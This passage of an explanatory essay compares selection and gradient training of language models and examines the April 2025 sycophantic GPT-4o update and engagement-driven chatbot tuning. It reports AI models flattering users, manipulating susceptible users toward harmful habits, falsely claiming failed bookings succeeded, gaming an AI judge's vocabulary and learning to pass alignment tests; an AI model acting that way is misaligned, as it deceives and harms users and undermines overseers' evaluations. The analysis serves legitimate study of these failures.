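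A single bit can also have large effects when it selects a training method. Gwern describes many systems as having a slow outer loop, such as bankruptcy or natural selection, that learns inefficiently but from real results, and a fast inner loop, such as a company's planning or an animal's brain, that learns efficiently but may be aiming at the wrong thing. In Gwern's example, a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt has one bit to divide among millions or billions of decisions, with no way to tell which of them mattered. So the inner loop does almost all the detailed learning, and the outer loop replaces it if it goes wrong.

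One of Gwern's examples is a group of 30 AI agents that learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned by gradient descent from points, which were plentiful but only loosely tied to winning. Between matches, population-based training selected agents by their victories and adjusted how much each kind of point counted for them. A chatbot developer who A/B tests two reward definitions does much the same thing. The choice between them provides one bit of information, but gradient training may then use the chosen definition for millions of weight updates. If that definition happens to reward flattery, the number of bits in the A/B test will greatly understate the effect on the model.

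Gwern sees the outer loop as a backstop because real outcomes eventually show when an inner loop has been optimizing for the wrong target. This works when the outcome is a company's bankruptcy, which is hard to fake. It works less well when the outer loop is a deployment metric, such as return rate or accuracy. A high score is also a real result, but unwanted influence can help produce it, and selecting on the score then rewards that influence.

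## How far selection can do the work of gradient training

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups improved language models without computing any gradients, and on many benchmark tasks they matched standard reinforcement learning or came close. Selection can evidently improve models a lot when scores are plentiful and easy to get. In a live product they rarely are, and a launch decision provides at most one bit of information.

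### Keeping the best of thousands of random changes

The simplest of these methods is RandOpt, which Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested on models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. It has four steps:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Score every copy on a small set of example problems, typically 200.
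3. Keep the 50 best copies and discard the rest.
4. Give each new problem to all 50 and return the most common answer.

Gan and Isola tested RandOpt on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, comparing it at equal training compute with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. RandOpt matched or beat both methods in most cases. On an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, it raised scores by 20 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and by 13 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

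Some of this improvement comes from the vote, not the selection. On school mathematics, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights originally scored 58.8%, while the best single copy scored 67.9% and a vote of 50 copies scored 76.4%. An A/B test usually ends with one winner, so the single copy's score is a better guide to what choosing a variant can achieve. The trained models also improved when a vote was taken over 50 of their answers, and with that vote the gap between the methods shrank as training went on.

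Choosing the single best of 5,000 copies conveys at most 12.3 bits, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic. The method works only if good copies are already common near the original. Gan and Isola measure how common with the *solution density*,

$$\delta(m) = \Pr\big[s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big],$$

which is the probability that a random change $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ raises the score $s$ by at least $m$. In the Qwen2.5 family, the density rose steadily with model size. RandOpt did nothing for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and began to pay off at around 1.5 billion. The good copies were mostly specialists, in that changes which helped on one task tended to hurt on others.

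An earlier objection was that selection for influence needs variants that differ in influence. The density of solutions around large models may make such variants easy to find. Gan and Isola suggest that this neighbourhood could contain many different "personalities" as well as skills, although they didn't measure this.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains but did not support the explanation given for them. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, and the study gave each copy of the model its own fixed, random preference for some tokens over others, without changing the weights. On MATH-500, this raised the OLMo model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, slightly above the 80.7% reached by changing the weights. Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote, with no selection, reached 77.7%, so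 about four fifths of the gain on this fairly strong model required no selection.

Selection mattered more for weaker models, though a higher score did not always mean better ability. When the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model sorted chemical reactions into classes, sampling and voting scored at most 6.9%, while RandOpt reached 24.9%. But the selected copies named the most common class for 76% of the test questions, and always naming that class would have scored 31.9%. Selection had mostly found copies that kept guessing the same answer, because that was enough to beat the other copies.

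### From picking winners to estimating a gradient

*Evolution strategies*, like RandOpt, start by making many randomly changed copies of a model and scoring each one. Cendra and colleagues explain that RandOpt then keeps the best copies as they are, while an evolution strategy averages all the changes, weighted by score, and applies the average to the original model.

A model with only two weights shows why this amounts to estimating a gradient. Suppose that raising the first weight by one unit adds 3 to the score and raising the second adds 1. A developer who doesn't know this tries four copies:

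| Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +4 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 |

Keeping the best copy moves both weights by the same amount, although the first affects the score three times as much. An evolution strategy instead multiplies each copy's change to a weight by that copy's score, then averages the results across the copies. This gives (4 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3 for the first weight and (4 − 2 − 2 + 4)/4 = 1 for the second. The strategy therefore recovers both slopes using only the finished copies and their scores.

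The same thing happens with billions of weights. Write $g$ for the gradient of the reward $R$, and let $\epsilon$ be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For a small change of size $\sigma$, the reward is roughly $R(\theta) + \sigma\, g \cdot \epsilon$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] \approx \sigma g.$$

Selection and gradient training are therefore two ends of a range. At one end, selection keeps only the top-scoring copy and discards the other scores. Keeping the top 50 copies uses more of the information in the scores, and weighting every copy by its score uses still more. With enough copies and small enough changes, this weighting produces a gradient step. Population-based training combines both methods, with gradient steps within each learner and copying between learners.

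Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to seven Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. Accuracy on Countdown rose by an average of 36 points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO given the same number of training evaluations.

A later study did not reproduce that lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on four tasks each, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 53% with the evolution strategy and 56% with GRPO, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 37% and 15%. Much of the original gap probably reflected how well each team had set up GRPO. The broader finding that a method without gradients can come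 close still holds. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) extended it to models with 32 billion weights in *Beyond the Best Guess*. When models could make more than about two attempts at each problem, those tuned with an evolution strategy solved more problems than those tuned with reinforcement learning.

It is odd that 30 copies are enough. In a model with 7 billion weights, the estimated gradient from 30 copies has a cosine similarity to the true one of at most about

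$$\sqrt{30 / 7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00007,$$

where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Nearly all of each step is noise. The usual explanation, which *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) attributes to Liang and colleagues, is that only a few directions in the space of weights have much effect on the score, so most of the noise is harmless.

Training with an evolution strategy can weaken a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that after 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and the model's accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense had fallen by about 10%.

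Evolution strategies may exploit a flawed score less readily than reinforcement learning does. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for how close its answers were in length to the shortest correct one. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless they also penalised it for moving too far from the original model, while the evolution strategy never did. They suggest that averaging over many slightly altered copies of the model favours behaviour that still scores well after small changes, which a narrow trick often doesn't. The result comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting, and it may not extend to flattery, which is a broader behaviour than the tricks they describe.

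These methods matter for influence mainly because an estimated gradient can include the ways a model's output changes the loss by changing the world. In the petrol example, training on recorded shortages produces no update at a forecast of 0.70. If the service publishes 0.69 in half of its cities and 0.71 in the other half, the expected losses are 0.2109 and 0.2093 respectively. The loss therefore falls by 0.08 per unit of forecast, which is the slope that training on recorded outcomes leaves out. If the service instead scored both forecasts on the shortages that followed a forecast of 0.70, their expected losses would be equal and the estimated slope would be zero.

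A gradient estimated from separate outcomes also rewards influence, so the absence of gradients isn't what makes selection reward it. But the estimate needs a lot of data, because detecting the difference between those two losses would take about 210,000 independent events for each forecast.

### Evolving prompts

A third method, GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), rewrites the system's prompts and leaves the weights alone. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt. In each round, the system tries a few problems with a prompt from the pool. A language model reads the attempts, along with feedback such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the new prompt does better on the same few problems, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on that set.

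Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, initially averaged 45.2% over six tasks, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 54.9% after GEPA. The tasks included multi-step question answering, fact checking, following instructions and mathematics. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a problem) on each task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. GRPO did better on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

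GEPA is efficient mainly because of the rewriting. Transcripts often show why a prompt failed, which a developer can't learn from the score alone. Most of GEPA's rollouts only help to choose between finished prompts. If we count only the rollouts that the rewriting model could learn from, GEPA needed between 6 and 179 to match GRPO's best validation score on four of the tasks.

GEPA's results also depend on how it picks prompts to rewrite. It chooses among all prompts that do best on at least one problem, so it keeps exploring several approaches. On four tasks, this improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when Agrawal and colleagues always rewrote the current best prompt. Always rewriting the best prompt tended to leave the search stuck refining one good idea.

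Later results support the gains but suggest that less of the improvement is new ability. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) describes a single GEPA run that raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, though a repeat might turn out differently. Part of the improvement came from a prompt that told the model to give only the final answer, in exactly the expected format. Formatting also accounts for some of RandOpt's gains. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics, Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 points of the final accuracy to corrected formatting and 12.3 to problems the original model had got wrong.

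Prompt search can also exploit a flaw in the scoring. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which an AI judge graded another model's reasoning about defects. One rewritten prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Wahi also notes that in other studies, simpler prompt searches or weight training worked better than GEPA on some tasks, so there is no general ranking of these methods.

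### Cheap scores and expensive ones

None of these experiments measured influence over outcomes. The answer to a Countdown puzzle stays the same whatever the model writes, so no candidate could score better by changing it. The experiments show how well selection can find a rewarded trait, but influence could be easier or harder to find than skill at puzzles.

They also depended on scores that arrive immediately and cost almost nothing. Scoring 5,000 copies on 200 problems takes a million answers, which a cluster of processors can produce quickly because the copies can run in parallel. Gan and Isola completed a smaller run, with 2,000 copies, in 3.2 minutes. At YouTube's pace of about a hundred experiments a week, testing 5,000 variants would take almost a year. Tests on Ash, the mental-health chatbot, covered up to three new prompts every 48 hours, and at that rate testing 5,000 would take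 about nine years.

The effects in product tests are smaller too. A gain of ten points shows up fairly clearly in 200 problems, but the average successful experiment on Airbnb's search results added only 0.3%. If 30% of a chatbot's users return the next day and the developer wants to detect a difference of one percentage point, the standard sample-size rule gives about 33,600 users per variant. Testing 5,000 variants would take 168 million users, which only a few products have.

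GEPA resembles product testing more than RandOpt does because it doesn't rely on thousands of random guesses. The AI agents that wrote Ash's prompts also avoided random guessing by working from recent conversations. If users tend to return after the chatbot agrees with them, an agent that studies those conversations could propose more agreement, even if nobody intended it. A few rounds of this might produce more influence than as many rounds with random variants, but none of these studies tested that.

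### Selecting with a test and training against it

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argues that selection differs from training in more than its slower speed, at least when a developer is using an imperfect test to look for something good.

In his example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning roughly one that has the goals its developers intended. A test gives the right verdict for 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a random idea, discards it if it fails the test, and tries another idea until a model passes. The chance that the passing model is aligned is

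$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average. The probability remains 50% however many attempts it takes, because each model that passes is a fresh draw from the same pool.

Now suppose the developer changes the training loss to penalize failing the test. If every misaligned model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights, training will probably make that change. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

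MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Asking passers-by at random works well, since few people who don't speak French can translate it. Advertising the sentence in advance, with a large prize, attracts people who have only looked up the translation.

The same calculation applies to a forecasting service that launches any variant with a better score than the current model. Suppose 10% of new variants predict better than the current model, and 90% of those get a better score. Of the remaining variants, 10% also get a better score, because they influence outcomes in a way that helps them. Half of the launched variants would then be better at predicting than the current model.

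Selection here has concentrated existing influence without creating any more. Variants that win only through influence make up 9% of the pool but 50% of the winners, a more than fivefold increase in a single step.

MacDermott's argument more strongly supports a separate test for the influence itself. If such a test rejected 90% of the variants that won through influence and 10% of the others, applying it to the winners above would raise the share of deserved launches from 50% to 90%. Ash's developers used their sycophancy check this way. If they had trained a model to pass the check, the model might have learned a form of flattery that the check didn't recognise, and a pass would have been much weaker evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

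The benefit of selection depends on the pool of candidate models and the test used to choose among them. MacDermott accepts that if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, selection raises the probability that the chosen model is aligned to only 2%. Candidates from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so if the first ten are bad in a way the test misses, the eleventh probably is too.

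### When failures guide the next candidates

Developers rarely draw each candidate model independently of the earlier ones. They look at what failed, change it and try again, and MacDermott himself notes that the usual search for good validation scores works this way. The question is how much this reduces the advantage of selection.

His numbers can be extended to give an idea. Out of 100 candidates, nine good ones and nine bad ones pass. The 82 failures consist of one good candidate and 81 bad ones. Suppose the developer adjusts a share $f$ of the failures until they pass, without making any bad candidate good, and discards the rest. The chance that a passing candidate is good becomes

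$$\frac{9 + f}{18 + 82f}.$$

| Share of failures adjusted until they pass | Chance that a passing candidate is good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 10% |

Even a little patching is harmful, because nearly all of the models that fail the test are bad. The last row is the same as training against the test, even if no step uses a gradient.

Cendra and colleagues' experiments show a mild version of this. They compared random selection with a guided search, which uses the scores so far to decide which weight changes to try next. With 200 candidates each, the guided search scored higher on the selection problems in all seven settings. On new problems it did better in five settings, but not in the two that used MATH-500. On MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-weight model, the guided search was better at finding candidates that suited the particular selection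 problems, scoring 63.8% on them against 61.8% for random selection, but it scored lower on new problems, 40.4% against 42.2%. The original model scored 41.0% on the new problems.

But guidance can also produce candidates that are better in fact, and a published reply to MacDermott makes much of this. The odds that a passing candidate is good are the odds before the test, multiplied by how much more often good candidates pass than bad ones:

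$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}.$$

Training against a test usually lowers the first factor on the right, but it may raise the second. In MacDermott's example, a method that made the test worthless would still give a better result if it raised the share of good candidates from 10% to 60%. The reply therefore recommends using failures mainly to learn which training ideas are bad, and then dropping them instead of patching the models they produced.

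There is some evidence that guided search can bring real improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, using the scores of earlier methods to build on them. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. However, the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. When Chen and colleagues gave them only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

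An ordinary product A/B test is more like the case with one test, since it often has a single main metric. How closely it resembles training depends on where the next candidates come from. Picking between two independently trained models once or twice a year is close to MacDermott's fresh draws. If a company's AI agents instead rewrite each winning prompt after studying which conversations brought users back, the process is much closer to training against the metric, even if the company never updates the model's weights.

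## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, largely because users had responded well to it in an A/B test. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The launch is the best documented case of a developer choosing a model by its effect on users. But OpenAI had also trained the model on user feedback, so selection was only one of the causes of the flattery.

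### How HH won

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), first published in The New York Times, gives the fullest account of the selection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for it.

Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, then kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

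HH also had to go through a hands-on review by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April.

Users began complaining almost immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, called GG, which it had released in late March.

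### What the two accounts establish

OpenAI published its own detailed explanation on 2 May. It matches the newspaper's report on the main events, but the two cover different parts of the selection.

| | The company's account | The newspaper's report |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | One updated model, combining many changes that staff had tested separately | Many versions, cut to a handful before the A/B test |
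| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and came back to it daily more often |
| Objection | Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off | The team responsible for tone said HH felt off |
| Fault in training | Several changes together weakened the main reward | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |

The company's account is the better evidence on why it launched the model, because the company admits a mistake in it. OpenAI writes that it weighed good evaluations and A/B test results against testers' subjective doubts, and launched the model because of the positive signals from users. The account doesn't mention HH, rival finalists or return rates, and the closest reference is to "usage patterns", which OpenAI lists among the things its A/B tests measure. The claim that HH beat several other versions, partly by bringing people back,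 therefore rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

The accounts also differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves but didn't record it as a test result.

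### How much training and selection each contributed

The flattery came from direct training. OpenAI uses many reward signals in reinforcement learning, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, so the problem may have appeared only when they were combined.

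The A/B test then helped HH, the flattering version, by ranking it above the other finalists and giving the company a reason to overrule the testers. If there were five finalists, choosing one conveyed at most 2.3 bits of information, which is enough to select a flattering model but not to create one.

The A/B test was also not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs up and thumbs down, the same feedback that the new reward came from. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. This is the problem in MacDermott's example of a developer who trains a model against the test meant to screen it.

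Return rates are a more independent measure, but probably only slightly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied users of the chatbot Meta AI. If the share of thumbs up in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training for thumbs up could also raise return rates.

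With the right data, OpenAI could work out how much each stage contributed to the flattery. Training's share is the difference in flattery between GG and the average finalist. Selection's share, the covariance term in the Price equation, is the difference between the average finalist and HH. The invented figures below give the percentage of replies that flatter the user.

| | GG | Average finalist | HH | Added by training | Added by selection |
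|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All finalists trained with the new reward | 10% | 18% | 20% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Only HH trained with the new reward | 10% | 12% | 20% | 2 points | 8 points |

Both rows fit everything OpenAI and the newspaper have published. Even in the second row, HH learned to flatter through training, and selection only determined that everyone got HH instead of another version. OpenAI may not have had such figures when it made the decision, because its launch process didn't yet include a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

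Without the A/B test, OpenAI might still have launched HH or a similar model, because the offline evaluations looked good. But it would have had less evidence to weigh against the testers' doubts.

Going back to GG didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A launch decision accepts or rejects a whole variant, so choosing one for its useful skills can also mean accepting its unwanted behavior.

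GG's flattery also matters for interpreting the A/B test. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, the test measured only the effect of what changed between them, including any added flattery. Several small changes like this could add up without any one of them causing a public outcry. HH was a large enough change that users noticed within hours or days, whereas GG had been the default for about a month.

### What a higher return rate shows

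If OpenAI assigned users at random and the difference in return rates was too large to be chance, HH's replies caused some people to return who otherwise wouldn't have. That entire increase is outcome influence, as it would be for any chatbot that had a higher return rate in such a test.

The fact that people came back to HH doesn't prove that it manipulated them. The April update also included work on memory and fresher data, and some people may have returned because the answers were more useful. To measure the flattery's effect, OpenAI would have to compare two versions that differed in little else. HH before and after the Sunday-night change to the system prompt came close to that, but OpenAI has published no comparison of their return rates.

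The angry reaction after launch doesn't prove that the A/B test was wrong, either. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the average user may have kept liking HH. Or flattery may be pleasant at first and become irritating with repetition. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, gives some support to the second explanation. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. HH wasn't the default for long enough to show which explanation is right.

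A lasting rise in return rates might still be bad for users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The developers of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, cite evidence that its heavier users improved more. Neither correlation shows that the chatbot caused the outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more and motivated patients may use Ash more. But if the relationship can differ this much between products, a developer can't assume that a higher return rate means users are better off.

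Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to HH, which was live for only a few days, and the cases can't be used to estimate the effect of the A/B test.

### Training directly on users' approval

Experiments with simulated users show how far direct training on approval can go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already received safety training, and repeated four steps:

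1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Gradient training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour in all four test settings. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users' gambling, drug use or violence. When a booking tool failed, it told customers that the booking had gone through. It left out the risks when people asked for advice about something dangerous, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

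In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded this behaviour. The model saw short profiles of the users, which described this 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. It learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else.

The model also learned to use subtler clues. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to target people whose profiles said they liked red, but not those who preferred blue. When the profiles and opening messages didn't indicate who was susceptible, the only clues were in the rest of the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

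Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking customers out of making them.

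These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens with real people. The booking tool failed every time, and users who followed dangerous advice always had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. However, Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became much more harmful, so the results weren't limited to one small model.

Williams and colleagues also select among checkpoints, reporting results for the one with the highest user ratings because a developer would probably choose it. They also tried training the model to imitate its best-rated conversations without using the worst-rated ones, which led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

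If training had already produced a model that targeted susceptible users, an A/B test could easily favour it. Suppose 30% of all users normally return the next day, and the model raises this to 60% among the 2% who are susceptible. The overall rate would rise from 30% to 30.6%. By the standard sample-size rule, a test with about 93,000 users per variant would have an 80% chance of detecting this gain. A developer who looked only at the average couldn't distinguish the gain from a small improvement for everyone.

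Nothing published about HH suggests that it targeted people in this way. It flattered users in general, including those who were making fun of it.

### Training on reactions from real users

Han and colleagues studied real users and found less alarming results. Users leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. The team trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in an A/B test, with at least a million user prompts for each.

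| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even though the user hadn't asked to stop. Its tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

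The roles of training and selection are easier to separate here than in the HH case. The three versions differed only in the weight on one reward, so the extra goodbyes came from training. But a company that launched whichever version got the most Love reactions would have picked the one with the most extra goodbyes. That version's lead in Love reactions over the middle version was nearly four standard errors, so luck would hardly have affected the choice.

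The habit a model learns depends on the signal. Meta's model learned to end conversations because users give hearts at the end, whereas HH did too much to keep them going. Meta's three versions might have ranked quite differently by number of returning users or messages per conversation.

Han and colleagues also found a way to compare models on Love reactions without testing them on users. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on Love reactions, the predicted score on 10,000 stored prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the reaction rate in A/B tests. They suggest using the prediction to help decide which models to release, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A developer could screen thousands of candidates this way. The method may work less well for return rates, which Han and colleagues say can be much harder to predict.

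### Launching models on engagement

Chatbot developers were already selecting for engagement two years before HH. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to fictional characters and AI friends. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to increase engagement without retraining the chatbot itself. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. A separate reward model, trained on past conversations, scored them, and the user saw the reply with the highest score.

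Chai then compared reward models in A/B tests. One 30-day experiment tested three of them against the same chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

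The reward model that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at keeping users. Chai normally ran a retention test only if a new reward model had lengthened conversations more than the best earlier one. Under that rule, if the second reward model had come after the first, Chai would not have tested it for retention, even though it kept more users. A quick first test can therefore determine which kind of influence is selected, even when the developer cares more about a later metric.

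Selection could also happen much more often at Chai than in launch decisions. Choosing one of four replies conveys up to 2 bits of information, so 50 replies can convey as much as the roughly 100 bits from Airbnb's 250 tested changes. These choices depend on a reward model's predictions rather than on what the user does next, but the model learned from millions of recorded conversations. Irvine and colleagues judged the results by conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention. None of these measures shows whether people came back because they enjoyed the app or because they had trouble staying away.

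Return rates remained important at OpenAI after HH. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition from other companies and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had, however, promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

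The most detailed disclosure from 2026 concerns Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to increase engagement, which they judge mainly by breadth and depth. Their largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Two of the models they trained to predict users' behaviour were reliable enough to help choose training examples. One predicted whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and the other whether the user would give a thumbs up.

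The failure of V12, one of Meta's versions, is a useful comparison with HH. During training, the team's reward model came to score V12's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. V12 had learned to get higher scores from the reward model without becoming more engaging. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the share of reward-model comparisons that a new version wins below 65%.

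An engagement test revealed the problem with V12 because users disliked responses that the reward model scored highly. It couldn't reveal HH's flattery this way, because the users in the test liked HH. A developer needs a separate measure to detect that kind of fault. Nie and colleagues list the production metrics that mattered most during development, including preachiness, false refusals, positive sentiment and overlong blocks of text, but the list has no measure of sycophancy.

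## How to test whether a winning version foresaw outcomes or changed them

The score alone can't show whether a winning version changed the outcomes behind it, but a developer can find out with further tests. The easiest test compares outcomes between variants. A harder one hides the forecasts from a random group, and the most demanding one issues randomly chosen predictions. Many developers only do an even easier check, which is whether the model stays accurate after launch. A model can pass that check while harming people by making its own predictions come true.

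### Why good accuracy after launch is no defence

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and the hospital treats only the patients predicted to survive longer, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

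Some invented survival rates show what happens to the model's accuracy:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60% | 40% |
| Hospital follows the model | 60% | 25% |

Medical researchers often judge a model by its *discrimination*, or how well it ranks patients. They usually measure this with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. If the two kinds of tumour are equally common, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68. The model looks better because more of the patients with poor predictions now die.

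Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well, even in a very simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, what a change in AUC means depends on the old and new treatment policies:

| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
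|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
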